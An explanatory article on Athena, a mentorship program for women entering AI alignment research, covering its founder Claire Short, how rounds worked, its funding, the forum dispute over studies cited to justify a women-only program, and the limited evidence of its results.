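# Athena, a mentorship program for women entering AI alignment research

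## What Athena was and how a round worked

Athena is a mentorship program for women and people of other marginalized genders who want to enter technical AI alignment research. Claire Short announced it in November 2023 and ran the first round in early 2024, when 12 established researchers mentored 13 fellows. A round takes about ten weeks. Each fellow works remotely on a research project, talks to a mentor every week or two, and joins the others for one week in person.

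AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. AI safety is the wider field of preventing serious harm from AI, including security and policy as well as alignment. Much of the technical work consists of experiments on trained models. LASR Labs, a program that brings newcomers into the field, offers projects on mechanistic interpretability (working out which computations inside a neural network produce its behavior), evaluation awareness (whether a model can detect that it is being tested) and model organisms (models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it).

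A software engineer or a physicist may have most of the skills for alignment research and still have no obvious way into the field. It is young, few university departments specialize in it, and employers want to see research that outsiders have had no chance to do. Mentorship programs lasting a few weeks or months help newcomers get that experience. A newcomer does one project under someone who already works in the field and, if it goes well, leaves with a piece of research, a reference and some colleagues. MATS, one of the larger programs, says it offers fellows mentorship, funding, a community and computing power for experiments. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says it has supported 446 researchers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has taken more than 200 people through its own fellowship since early 2025, and LASR Labs lists PIBBSS, the Pivotal Research Fellowship and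 ERA as similar programs.

Athena is far smaller than MATS. An earlier program in this area also restricted its places by gender. Five months before Short's announcement, Epoch AI (2023) and the Forecasting Research Institute opened a mentorship program for women, non-binary people and trans people of all genders, though it focused on forecasting how AI will develop.

### The founder

Short had come into the field through MATS herself. She did independent AI safety research as a research fellow in its third cohort, when the program was still called SERI MATS. She then worked as an operations manager at the Atlas Fellowship in Berkeley, a program for talented high-school students.

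Short's scientific training is in neuroscience. She sought funding for a second round through Manifund, a website where projects publish funding applications and donors question and fund them. Her application, *Athena 2.0*, lists three years in a behavioral neuroscience lab at the University of Illinois and a year of work on Netpyne, brain simulation software. She also led studies for a startup, Jhourney, that used EEG, the recording of electrical activity through the scalp, to look for brain signals that accompany a particular meditative state. *Claire Short*, a Foresight Institute profile, adds animal research on impulsive decision making and describes her as looking to biological systems for hypotheses about AI safety. During a residency at Epistea, she worked with the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group on applying active inference, a theory of how brains perceive and act, to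 AI.

The rest of Short's experience is in teaching and organizing. She taught programming courses, monitored educational programs for Thaki, a group that helps teachers and refugee students, and organized workshops at an artist residency. This experience mattered a good deal for Athena because, as she wrote afterwards, she was responsible for every part of planning and running the first round. She had some help. In her earlier Manifund application, for the first round, she mentioned colleagues who had worked at Atlas and MATS and on other AI safety retreats, but she didn't name them or say what each did.

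### Getting in

*Announcing Athena* (Short, 2023) opened applications on November 7 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Short called the participants "scholars" in the post and "fellows" later. She asked for women and people of other marginalized genders who had some experience of research or of technical work in industry. Applicants could be hoping to move into alignment from elsewhere, or could have already done a little alignment work and want more support. She set no degree requirement and encouraged applicants with non-traditional backgrounds and interdisciplinary interests. Athena was therefore aimed at a higher level than an introductory course, for people who could already do technical work but were not yet established in alignment.

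Short did not define "marginalized genders" in Athena's eligibility criteria, so a trans man, for example, would have had to ask whether he could apply. Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute had specified who could apply to their program, including trans people of all genders. Later text from Athena's website mentions only women, which could reflect a narrower rule but could just as easily be shorthand.

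Applicants first answered written questions online by December 3, less than four weeks after the announcement. Candidates then had an interview with Short and one other AI safety researcher, and some might also have an interview with a prospective mentor. Short planned to start in January, so all the interviews and the matching had to fit into roughly a month that included the winter holidays.

Short did not describe how she would match fellows with mentors. The optional interview suggests that mentors had some say in whom they took on, which would make sense, since a mentor who works on interpretability can give only limited help to a fellow working on another topic. Mentors volunteered through a separate form, as did people who wanted only to give a talk. Neither the announcement nor the funding applications state how many people applied, so we can't tell from them how selective the program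 was.

The week in Oxford narrowed the pool a little further. Short offered financial aid to people who could not otherwise afford the journey. But one LessWrong user, "the gears to ascension", replied to the announcement that they would have applied if they had not nearly used up the time they could spend in the UK that year.

### Mentors, meetings and the rest of the week

Short's two main goals for the program were to make qualified women feel more welcome in technical AI safety and to connect them with researchers who would hold them accountable for a project. Mentor meetings were the main way to achieve the second goal. For the first round, she planned weekly one-to-one meetings of an hour each.

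Athena's undated sign-up form for mentors describes a slightly smaller commitment, a conversation "ideally once every 1 or 2 weeks". In these conversations, the mentor would comment on the research direction and findings, answer questions, and help the fellow refine the research question and method. Mentors would also introduce fellows to other people in the field when that would help the project. They could choose to attend part of the retreat.

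The form does not call for mentors to supply a project, check code or write a paper with the fellow. It refers throughout to the mentees' own research questions, which suggests that the fellow owned the project and the mentor advised on it. This arrangement takes little of a busy researcher's time, which probably made it easier to find 12 mentors. It is also demanding for the fellow, who has to choose a workable question early, with perhaps one or two conversations to test it in.

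*AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women*, Athena's website text for a later round, sets a minimum of 20 hours a week for ten weeks, or 200 hours in all. Weekly one-hour meetings would give a fellow about ten hours with her mentor, or 5% of that minimum. Meetings every other week would give her five hours, or 2.5%. Short planned two months of remote work for the first round, which would mean eight or nine hours with a mentor at one meeting a week. She did not publish how many hours those fellows were supposed to work.

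The fellow spent nearly all of her time without her mentor, so the rest of the program had to provide some of her support. Short planned weekly research talks, workshops and training sessions on technical skills and research methods, and social events with AI safety organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe. Fellows would also have "support specialists" to help them work through problems of culture or productivity, and could get help paying for compute, travel and lodging. They also had each other's company, which Short considered a purpose of the program in itself because she wanted them to see that plenty of women already work in the field.

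Athena differed from MATS in its schedule as much as in its gender restriction. MATS generally asks for 40 hours a week and holds its program in Berkeley. Athena fellows worked 20 hours a week from home, so they could keep a part-time job or finish a degree, and they had to be away for only one week. They missed the daily contact with other researchers that a shared office provides, and the retreat was meant to make up for some of that.

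Short also promised fellows help after the program. In the announcement, she described this as support in finding roles and grants. On Manifund, she described it as placement into research groups for fellows who wanted to collaborate, "paid or unpaid", plus an alumni page to keep people involved. The Manifund wording is more cautious, and someone who read only the announcement could easily have expected something closer to a job at the outset. An unpaid collaboration can still be worthwhile and may well lead to a job.

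### The first round

Claire Short wrote on her Manifund page that she had run the program "in the winter". In her application for the second round, she reported that the winter program had 12 mentors, 13 fellows and 2 "retreat fellows", and that more than 25 people attended the in-person week in Oxford.

Short does not explain what a retreat fellow was. Presumably these two came for the Oxford week and had no mentor afterwards, since she elsewhere gives the size of the program as 13 people. If all 15 attended, more than ten of the people in Oxford were not fellows. Short mentions new speakers joining each day, so a fellow would have met a fair number of working researchers that week, possibly more than in the two months that followed. There were 12 mentors for the 13 fellows, so if each fellow chose a mentor from that group, at least one mentor took on more than one fellow.

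All these figures come from Short, and they show that the main parts of the plan went ahead: the mentors, the fellows and the retreat. They give less evidence of how closely the round followed its timetable. Short does not report how often mentors and fellows met, how many workshops took place, or what the fellows worked on.

Very few participants appear by name. The website text includes comments from anonymous fellows and from one named mentor, Adría Alonso. He is probably Adrià Garriga-Alonso, though the name is the only evidence. According to the profile *Adrià Garriga-Alonso* at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, Garriga-Alonso was a scientist there and studied what goals a trained system ends up with when it has learned to plan. He had previously worked on interpretability at Redwood Research and earned a doctorate at Cambridge. If the identification is right, at least one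 mentor was an experienced specialist in the kind of technical work Athena wanted its fellows to do.

### A second round, and when it was to happen

After the first round, Short began looking for funding to run another. She wrote that many people had been asking when they could apply, and she asked readers to help fund the program and recommend mentors. The plans she and Athena published for later rounds differ from the first round and from each other. The latest dated plan is *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*, a listing on an opportunities board for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited resources.

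| Plan | Subject | Retreat | Remote work | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, first round | Technical AI safety | One week in Oxford, at the start | Two months | From January 2024 |
| Manifund, second round | Technical AI safety and governance | One week in the UK or Europe, at the start | Two months | From January or February 2025 |
| Athena, website text | Technical AI alignment | One week in November, during the program | Ten weeks, at least 20 hours a week | October 14 to December 22, no year |
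| *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* | Technical AI alignment and safety | One week during the program, place undecided | Ten weeks | Deadline August 25, 2025 |

A week in Oxford followed by two months of remote work comes to between nine and ten weeks, so the ten-week version is about as long and mostly moves the retreat. Short did not explain the change. With a start on October 14, a week in November would fall somewhere between the third week and the seventh. Fellows would arrive with a project under way, which they could show to the visiting researchers and get help with any problems so far. In the Oxford version, they met before the remote mentorship began and could discuss their ideas with a group before committing to one. That order may be better for somebody new to research, since a badly chosen question is hard to fix in week five. On the other hand, a retreat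 in the middle gives people a reason to keep going through a long stretch of working alone.

The subject also differs. For the second round, Short proposed adding governance, meaning research on the laws, policies and institutions that could keep AI safe. Governance no longer appears in the website text, which covers only technical alignment.

The website text gives the round's dates as October 14 to December 22 but no year, and it is known from a third-party copy that may not match the last version Athena published. The dates fit 2024 better, since they cover ten complete calendar weeks that year, Monday to Sunday, but run from a Tuesday to a Monday in 2025. However, Short wrote in an application on Manifund that the second round would start in January or February 2025. Austin Chen, one of Manifund's founders, later reopened that application for donations through October 15. If he did so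 in 2024, as seems likely, a round starting on October 14 would already have been under way when donations closed.

The board entry suggests 2025. It describes the same ten-week format, and its August 25 deadline would leave seven weeks for interviews and matching before a mid-October start. The entry is weak corroboration, though, because its text is labeled as AI-generated and most likely draws on Athena's own website. On balance, 2025 seems the better guess, but the deadline and shared format don't prove it.

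The website quotes only fellows and mentors from 2024. If the text does date from 2025, the round planned for January or February of that year probably never took place, because its fellows would have been the obvious people to quote. The two sets of dates would then belong to a single second round that was postponed by most of a year. It is unclear whether that round took place, since Short's application, the website text and the board entry all describe a round still to come and none reports that it was completed.

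## Why a program for women, and the dispute over the evidence

In her announcement, Short gave four arguments for restricting the program by gender. She argued that women in alignment research meet obstacles that discourage them or drive them out, that diverse teams do better research, that women benefit from learning among women, and that governments will need a wider range of experts to advise them on AI. The arguments are independent, so a reader could doubt that diversity improves research and still support Athena because the field is losing capable women. Several people who commented on the announcement took roughly that view.

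### The four arguments

Short first described the field's culture as male-dominated and potentially unwelcoming to people outside its usual demographic. Women may face open or unconscious bias, and often have different obligations at home. They may also be isolated, with few other women to look to, and face "unwanted approaches for romantic relationships by male colleagues". To recruit and keep qualified women, she proposed providing mentors, support during the round and help afterwards.

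Short gave no figure for the shortage of women. The closest thing to a figure in the discussion came from a woman who had worked full-time in AI safety for five years. She wrote that she was often the only woman at lab meetings and workshops, but had noticed much more gender diversity among people who had joined in the previous two years than among those who had joined at least five years earlier. These are one person's impressions from late 2023, and they can't be used to calculate women's share of the field.

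The argument about research quality is more ambitious. Short wrote that research had "consistently shown" that diverse teams find more innovative solutions, and that knowledge in a male-dominated science usually grows when more women enter it. If she is right, a fellow who later joins a research group improves the group's work as a whole, in addition to contributing her own research.

Short cited two studies from 2008 to argue that women gain from all-women programs. This argument is the most relevant to admitting only women, because a mixed program that recruited hard among women could also put more of them into research teams and advisory jobs.

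Short's longer-term argument was about policy. Politicians who legislate on AI will turn to technical experts, and she feared that experts of one type would produce policies that reflected only people like themselves. To support this, she quoted Oxfam on women in parliaments.

### Larks checks the sources

Short also posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the dispute took place. A user called Larks looked up the four sources Short had linked and concluded that they had "very little scientific merit". Larks was suspicious of this kind of research in general, arguing that the researchers often know what they want to find, use small samples and do not pre-register their studies. Pre-registering a study means publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results.

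Short had linked a *National Geographic* article to support the claim that knowledge grows when women join a science. The article, *Why It's Crucial to Get More Women Into Science* (Del Giudice, 2014), describes several cases in which researchers had overlooked women. In 2013, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration advised women to halve their doses of the sleeping pill Ambien after learning that the drug stays in their bodies longer than in men's. Larks replied that female scientists may well understand women better, but that AIs are neither female nor male, so such cases have little to do with a subject like interpretability.

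Larks also objected that the article makes no real claim about women's involvement "directly correlating" with understanding, and pointed out that it never uses the word "correlate". The article does report such a claim in other words. Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford, tells Del Giudice that many fields show a "direct link" between the number of women and the growth of knowledge. Scott Page, who studies diversity at the University of Michigan, adds that more varied teams have a better chance of real innovation. So Short's summary was close to her source, though "correlates" suggests statistics that Schiebinger did not give. Schiebinger's examples were history, primatology, biology and medicine. In most of these fields the sex of the people or animals under study can plainly matter, so Larks was right that this evidence tells us little about alignment.

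The next source was *A Qualitative Investigation of an All-Female Group in a Software Engineering Course Project*, by Anthony Cox and Maryanne Fisher. Short reported that women in a single-sex group had enjoyed the work more, felt more comfortable and better supported, and performed above the level of the all-male groups in the class. Larks answered that the study covered seven women on one group project, with no control group or random assignment, and that the researcher had taken part. The paper's title, as listed in the dblp computer science bibliography under *Journal of Information Technology Education, Volume 7* (2008), supports Larks's point that the study covered one group on one project.

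Some of Larks's tests don't suit a study of that kind. Blinding and pre-registration are standards for experiments, while qualitative researchers try to describe how people experienced something and often take part themselves. Larks also took a remark about avoiding "rigid marking schemes" as a sign of bias, though teachers can have other reasons to mark group projects flexibly. But Short used the study as evidence that an all-female setting raises performance, and a single group can't show that, because these seven women might have done just as well in mixed groups.

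Larks was less fair to the other study. By Larks's account, 74 participants in a women-in-science program gave it good reviews and said it had made them more likely to do science. The only student described as changing her major had moved from biology to exercise physiology, which Larks considered a step away from core science. But in *From marginality to legitimate peripherality*, Kahveci, Southerland and Gilmer (2008) also followed the program, at a college in the southeastern United States, for two and a half academic years. They observed and interviewed three participants in depth, and added a questionnaire and interviews with a broader range of students.

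Following participants closely does not show what they would have done without the program, and women who join a support program may already be unusually determined to stay in science. Kahveci and colleagues wrote that the program had "great potential" to help women move from the margins of science into full participation. Short wrote that it had helped them, a slightly stronger claim. The study is more useful for its advice on design. Kahveci and colleagues recommend many different events, with social and emotional as well as intellectual support, and they think such programs need not cost much. Athena's mix of talks, social events and support specialists fits that advice well.

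Larks complained that the page linked for the Oxfam quotation gave no evidence for it. The quotation is from Winnie Byanyima, then executive director of Oxfam International, who was speaking to the news agency IPS at a meeting in Santiago, Chile. It appears in Truthout's *Everyone Benefits From More Women in Power* (2015). Short's sentence just before the quotation, on the benefits of women's participation in decision-making, closely follows the opening of the same article, where the reporter summarizes what speakers at the meeting said. Byanyima mentioned research but was talking about women who hold public office and the laws they promote. An adviser who explains to a minister how to test an AI model has a different job and much less power. The quotation therefore gives little support for having a wider range of advisers, though that may still be a good idea.

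### Stronger studies of teams

Coveney, Bago d'Uva and García-Gómez (2024) tested a related claim with a better design. They studied a first-year economics course in which students worked in randomly assigned pairs on documents, data analysis and presentations. Random pairing matters because students who choose their own partners may sort themselves by ability. All-male pairs got significantly lower grades than mixed or all-female pairs, even after the researchers allowed for each student's individual ability. The differences were modest, with all-female pairs scoring about 17% of a standard deviation higher than all-male pairs and mixed pairs about 15% higher.

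This gives Short some support, but for a slightly different claim than hers. Mixed pairs did not do better than pairs of two women, as they should have if a mixture of perspectives had caused the improvement. Students in mixed pairs, especially the women, also reported worse outcomes, which supports her argument for all-women settings more than her argument for diverse teams.

*Gender-dependent Contribution, Code and Creativity in a Virtual Programming Course* (2022) points to little effect of either kind. It compared girls in an all-girl group with girls in two mixed groups, and did the same for boys, on seven measures including enjoyment, engagement and the number of correct tasks. Only one of the 28 comparisons was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. The researchers suspected that the small number of girls in one of the mixed groups contributed to this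 result. With groups that small, they could also have missed a real difference.

Westh, Inie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 138 students on an introductory programming project, who worked in groups of three with either one woman or none. Many of the women reported low confidence early in the project. That fits what Short wrote about isolation, but since every woman was the only one in her group, the study can't show whether having other women in the group would have helped.

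### Arguments that do without the studies

A commenter whom others call Lewis suggested a simpler case for Athena, that "we need everyone we can get". If many people who could do AI safety research feel unwelcome because of their gender, the field loses their work, which is a serious loss even if mixed teams are no better than all-male ones. Lewis valued diversity for its own sake but saw that this argument would also persuade people who did not. Larks had already come close to accepting it. If Short had simply argued that some women like single-sex programs and that offering one would help recruitment, Larks wrote, "I would have said fair enough."

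The argument still needs evidence that women stay away or leave. The woman with five years in the field offered some from her own experience. She agreed with Larks that the studies were weak and wished for better ones. She did not expect them, because useful outcomes are hard to define, the research is expensive, and political pressure pushes researchers toward a particular answer. She described the community as much less openly hostile to women than neighboring ones. But for a while, she wrote, "it felt like every senior researcher" she asked for mentorship tried to date her instead and avoided her when she refused. She said this had seriously damaged her career.

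Her account comes from one person, but it is the most persuasive evidence in the discussion because it explains how the damage happens. A newcomer who loses several possible mentors in this way loses her route into the field. This is less likely when an organizer matches fellows with mentors, and a fellow could presumably complain to that organizer. The commenter also wanted senior women to be easier to reach. Athena did less to guarantee this, since Short did not reserve the mentor places for women.

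The same commenter thought the effect of researchers' backgrounds on research quality depended on the topic. She placed AI safety work on a rough spectrum from "fundamental" to "applied". Fundamental work is about understanding and controlling AI behavior at all, and includes interpretability and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. She thought a researcher's background makes no difference in this work. Applied work deals with how AI affects groups of people. One of her examples was training a model on human ratings of its answers when the raters want different things. She expected different backgrounds to help "a whole lot" in applied work, because researchers with different lives may notice different problems.

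This division seems sensible, but accepting it means accepting Larks's point about interpretability, and that Short's argument is strongest for topics that make up only part of technical alignment. Another commenter thought Larks had drawn the wrong lesson from the *National Geographic* article. The commenter suggested that seat belts may have served pregnant women badly because nobody had put these women on the research agenda, and that mostly male teams could make similar omissions in AI. That is possible, but the commenter called the seat-belt explanation speculation and did not name an omission in alignment research.

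Another suggestion was that the benefit might come from expertise. Women are more likely than men to have trained in biology or psychology, so recruiting them could bring in ideas from those subjects. One critic agreed but replied that Athena should then favor applicants with those backgrounds. Short had welcomed interdisciplinary applicants but had not promised them preference, and a program open to all genders could recruit biologists just as well.

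The commenters also argued about the criticism itself. One woman wrote that the long critical replies were discouraging and would put her off starting a project in AI safety or effective altruism. She added that much AI safety work rests on forum posts and preprints, so it seemed odd to demand peer-reviewed proof here. A critic answered that weak evidence deserves criticism on any topic, and that people who share the critics' doubts mostly keep quiet for fear of being called bigoted. The woman later deactivated her account, and another commenter took this as a sign that programs like Athena were worth supporting. It is a weak sign, because people close accounts for many reasons. Her complaint is still compatible with Larks's findings, since a long public argument about the studies can put women off even if the studies are poor.

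### The exchange over hiring

One supporter of Athena wrote that there seemed to be strong evidence that women are excluded from male-dominated workplaces. A critic asked for that evidence and cited a large review of academic science that found an advantage for women in hiring. Another commenter said the critic came close to cherry-picking, because the review had also found parity in three of the six areas it examined and an advantage for men in two.

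The review is almost certainly Kahn, Ceci and Williams (2023), *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science*, which matches that description. The three disagreed about gender bias when they started and spent nearly five years testing each other's views against research from 2000 to 2020. They looked only at tenure-track jobs, meaning professorships that are permanent or can become so. The table also draws on a summary with the same title from the review's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science.

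| Domain | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women ahead | Clearest in mathematical fields, including computer science; equal or slightly behind in life sciences, psychology and social sciences |
| Grant funding | Parity in the US | More than 2 million applications; men ahead in Europe and Canada |
| Journal acceptance | Parity | 410,504 submissions |
| Recommendation letters | Parity | Nine studies of letters for would-be professors |
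| Teaching ratings | Women behind | Lower ratings although their students learn as much |
| Salary | Women behind | A gap of 3.6% after adjusting for rank, field, experience and similar factors |

Both commenters described the review accurately. The critic's claim was about hiring, where Kahn and colleagues do find an advantage for women. This is evidence against the idea that employers turn qualified women away, at least in universities. It is much weaker evidence about whether women avoid alignment research or leave it.

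Hiring rates cover only people who apply. The critic quoted Stankovic and Aspray's 2003 audit of computer science hiring in the United States and Canada. In that audit, women with new doctorates applied for six jobs on average and men for 25. Women received 0.55 offers per application and men 0.19, which works out to about three offers for the average woman and nearly five for the average man. Women did better per application partly because they applied more selectively, as the auditors observed, but the audit does not explain why they applied for so few jobs.

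Women can also get jobs and later leave them. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the reviewers found that women publish as much as men while working as researchers, but have more career interruptions, leave academia more often and have shorter careers there. The critic used this review against one argument for Athena, but the economist Anne Preston, in a commentary on it, suggested something quite similar to Athena. She argued that academic careers are still arranged in ways that discourage women from entering or staying, and her proposed remedies included more formal mentoring.

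Alignment researchers also work in a different job market. Many are at companies or small nonprofits, where a newcomer may depend heavily on personal introductions. The critic acknowledged having seen nothing on hiring in technology companies, and the psychology news site PsyPost lists the review's narrow focus as a limitation, since bias might take other forms elsewhere in the workforce. Sexual harassment was also not one of the six domains. The commenter who raised the cherry-picking charge called harassment the key issue, and the critic agreed that it was a problem. Finding out whether these things drive women from alignment would require following people who enter or consider entering the field and asking those who drop out why.

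### Short's reply

Short told the commenters that she regretted emphasizing the papers, which she had meant as additional insights, not proof of the program's value. She had based the program mainly on recent interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism, which had "revealed specific patterns and issues". She did not say in her reply how many women she had interviewed or what the patterns were, so readers could not judge this evidence as Larks had judged the papers. The interviews were probably more relevant than the papers, though, since the women knew the field she wanted to change.

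She also rejected the idea that Athena had to choose between diversity and reducing existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Intuitively, she still expected more diversity to bring a wider range of ideas about that risk. But she now put more weight on supporting qualified women who might otherwise leave, which is close to Lewis's argument. She wrote that they would have to "let the results speak for themselves", whether the program succeeded or became a learning experience.

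One commenter then asked Short to state in advance what would count as success or failure, perhaps through Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. Another pointed out that if she bet and won, she would be taking money from her doubters. Short did not reply to the request. A useful criterion would have depended on which argument she wanted to test. Testing the argument about retention would require counting the fellows still doing alignment work after a year or two, and testing the one about research quality would require some way to judge the teams they joined.

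## What Athena cost and what is known of its results

Funders gave or promised Athena about $160,000 in four known sums. The two donations through Manifund are the most certain, because Short's transaction record there shows that the money arrived and that she withdrew all of it. The records for the two larger sums don't show whether they were paid.

| Round | Source | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
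| First | Lightspeed Grants | $52,400 | List of recommended grants; Short mentions a Lightspeed grant |
| First | Donations through Manifund | $20,000 | Donated and withdrawn |
| Second | Long-Term Future Fund, July 2024 | $80,000 | Third-party list of grants |
| Second | Donations through Manifund | $8,000 | Donated and withdrawn |

### Paying for the first round

Lightspeed Grants gave small projects money quickly. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, ran it, and the main funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to its announcement, *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, an application should take an hour or two to write, and about five evaluators would assess it. Lightcone chose the evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and their references. If Short met the July deadline, she applied about four months before she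 announced Athena. The evaluators judged a plan and the person behind it, so their approval doesn't show how well the program later worked.

The amount appears in a list of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which helps Tallinn and other donors decide what to support. The entry is labeled "Short Women in AI Safety", with no purpose or receiving charity. It almost certainly refers to Athena, because many other entries also combine a surname with a subject, and Short wrote in her first Manifund application that she had a Lightspeed grant for part of what she had requested. Her $52,400 grant was close to the middle of the Lightspeed recommendations in the list, which range from $1,000 to $493,000.

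Lightspeed split the grant into two payments, $30,400 and then $22,000. Short sought more money through Manifund to bring more participants to the retreat and to pay the people who had already been working on the program for some months. At least some of that work was presumably unpaid until then.

The Lightspeed grant and the Manifund donations total $72,400, or about $5,600 for each of the 13 fellows. This assumes that Lightspeed paid both parts, that Short spent everything on the first round, and that she had no other income for it. Without the second Lightspeed payment, the figure falls to about $3,900. With both payments, but counting the two retreat fellows, it is about $4,800. Money from another funder or from Short herself would raise the figure.

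The calculation also leaves out unpaid work. Neither of Short's applications mentions paying mentors. If each fellow met with a mentor for the planned hour a week over eight or nine weeks, the mentors spent between 104 and 117 hours in meetings alone. Speakers and workshop leaders gave additional time. These were researchers with other work to do, so the program used the field's time as well as the funders' money.

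### Paying for the second round

The second round's $80,000 is the least certain of the four sums because it comes from a third-party site that collects grant records. EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, ran the Long-Term Future Fund as one of several funds for donors. EA Funds' *Grants Database* is the original record of the fund's grants, but it lists grants that EA Funds has recommended, so even an entry there would not prove that Short received the money.

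Short wrote in her second application on Manifund that she had no funding yet for another round. If the July 2024 date is right, she probably wrote this before the fund decided and did not update it. She planned to spend the money on travel, a venue and food for the retreat, operations staff, and computing or other research needs. The first application mentioned only travel and pay, so the second gives a better idea of what a round costs.

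The second round's known funding is $88,000, about a fifth more than the first's. That would be nearly $6,800 per fellow if there were 13 again, but Short did not publish a planned number, and it is unclear whether the round took place. She can't return to the Long-Term Future Fund for a third round because EA Funds has closed it and opened a Transformative AI Fund instead (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*).

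Manifund had reopened Short's application at the request of Ryan Kidd, the MATS co-director and a Manifund regrantor, someone who regularly funds projects through the site. His request weakly suggests that he thought well of Athena, and he was better placed than most people to judge it because some of its fellows went on to MATS. But Short had been a MATS fellow herself, so he may have asked because he knew and trusted her. Her transaction record does not name the donors of the $8,000.

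### Neel Nanda's question

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, read Short's second application and Athena's website and still couldn't tell how well the first round had gone. He asked her on Manifund what evidence she had, particularly about how much difference Athena had made to what its fellows would have done anyway. He pointed out that a fellow who went on to MATS might have got in without Athena. He also asked whether she had surveyed the fellows afterwards or several months later, though he acknowledged that the program had ended too recently to provide much data.

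His question matters a good deal to a funder. If the first round cost $72,400, Athena spent about $5,600 per fellow. The cost per researcher added to the field depends on how many of the 13 fellows entered alignment research only because of the program. It was about $24,000 if three did and $72,400 if one did. If all 13 would have entered anyway, Athena added nobody to the field, though it may still have made them happier or better researchers, or got them there sooner.

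The MATS program has a limited number of places, so an Athena fellow who gets one may displace another applicant. The field then gains only the difference between what the two would contribute, which could be large if Athena found someone exceptional, or close to nothing.

Short replied that she had surveyed participants before, during and after the program and that the feedback was positive overall. She had not asked directly about counterfactual value and wasn't sure that asking was the best way to find out, perhaps because of her background in psychology. She invited other suggestions.

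Her doubt is reasonable, because a fellow can only guess what she would have done without Athena, and someone who has just spent a happy week in Oxford may give the program too much credit. But Short interviewed candidates before choosing them, and she could have asked each one where else she had applied and what she would do if Athena turned her down. Athena probably made less difference to a fellow with an offer from another program than to one who planned to stay in her software job. Short could also have followed up the applicants who narrowly missed a place, although one round is too small to detect anything but a very large effect. For example, if six of 13 fellows and three of 13 near misses were working in alignment a year later, chance could easily explain the gap.

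### The survey

Short offered Nanda the closest question she had, which was whether respondents believed that enrolling in Athena "will offer distinctive advantages or methods" for entering the alignment field that they could not find elsewhere. Ten said yes, one said the program was good but so were other AI fellowships, and one said "to some extent".

If all 12 answers came from the program's 13 fellows, the response rate was excellent, and the result is a good record of what this group thought. It is a much rougher guide to what future fellows would think, because the group was small and was not a random sample of the women who might join Athena. These women had all chosen to apply, and Short had selected them. Even with a random sample of 12, the share of potential fellows who would say yes could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

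The question's wording is a bigger problem than the numbers. "Will offer" suits someone who is about to start, so the question may have measured what fellows expected from Athena rather than what they got. Short did not tell Nanda which of her surveys it came from. The answer that the program "is good" sounds like it came from someone who had seen some of it, which suggests a later survey, but a fellow could also have written it at the start out of goodwill. If the answers came before the program, they show that Short recruited people who believed in the idea.

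Even an answer from the last day would not settle Nanda's question. A fellow might say yes because she had never been in a room full of female alignment researchers, even if she would certainly have got into MATS without Athena. The fellow who thought other fellowships were just as good might have been rejected by all of them, in which case Athena could have made a bigger difference to her than to those who said yes. The question fellows answered also combines several possible advantages, so Short cannot tell from a yes whether to keep the retreat, the mentors or the restriction to women. Fellows also had a reason to be polite, because they were answering an organizer who had promised to help them find research groups afterwards.

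### Testimonials and later careers

One fellow wrote on Athena's website that she felt much more confident about applying for jobs and doing her own research, and that she finally had a sense of what the field was. She had also made connections she expected to last. Short had set out to provide confidence and contacts, among other things.

Another fellow was glad to see women interested in the field, because seeing so many men had made her start to think of it, without meaning to, as a "male thing". Short had a similar reason for bringing the fellows together. The same fellow was excited to meet people who had come to AI safety from outside effective altruism, which suggests Athena reached somewhat beyond the movement whose forums and funders had supported it. People outside the movement are less likely to hear about the other programs, so reaching them matters for Athena's counterfactual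 value.

Adría Alonso, the mentor quoted on the page, comes closest to answering Nanda. He wrote that Athena brings in some competent researchers "that otherwise may not have" entered the field. A mentor can judge fellows' competence better than they can judge their own, but Alonso probably knew only one or two fellows well, and he said only that they "may" not have entered otherwise. All three comments appear on a page meant to attract applicants, which was unlikely to include criticism.

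Short wrote on Manifund that past participants had gone on to MATS and other AI safety research programs, but she did not name them or say how many there were. Admission to MATS means that selectors with no stake in Athena thought these fellows promising. Her statement would be true whether two of the 13 had been admitted, an ordinary result for technically qualified people who were already applying to such programs, or seven, which would be impressive even given Nanda's objection.

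Short also told Nanda that she was working on a retrospective, which she would share with interested potential funders. No retrospective is public, though funders may have seen a private version. No known paper or forum post credits Athena, but the fellows may still have produced research. Ten weeks of part-time work is a short time to finish a paper, and a fellow who published a year later might have thanked her mentor but not the program.

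### What MATS and PIBBSS published

Athena has published little, which is common among AI safety organizations. Kidd wrote on Manifund, in support of a project to analyze the impact of such organizations, that he knew of "very little" public work of this kind. But two programs that ran at about the same time did publish retrospectives, which suggest what Short's could have contained. The retrospectives can't be used to rank the three programs, because the programs differ in length, budget and the people they admit.

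Kidd and seven others wrote a retrospective on the MATS program of winter 2023–24, which overlapped with Athena's first round. In it, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain the reasons for each part of the program, evaluate its effects and identify improvements. They also describe the 63 scholars who took part, 48% of whom were still studying for a degree. These details help in interpreting later results, because a second-year student and an experienced engineer who each publish a similar paper a year later have probably not gained equally from the program.

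Some of those scholars continued into a four-month extension from April to July 2024. In a separate retrospective on the extension, MATS reported that 75% of its 36 scholars, or 27 people, had published results in some form, which included anything from a conference paper to a forum post or a body of code. A program with a stricter definition of publication would report a lower rate for the same work. The figure also describes people who had already been through the main program and had four more months to finish.

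MATS surveyed these scholars at the end of the extension, then interviewed them and ran another survey about five months later. The delay is useful because a survey on the last day measures enthusiasm fairly well but comes too early to capture most job offers and conference decisions. Nanda had asked Short about something similar.

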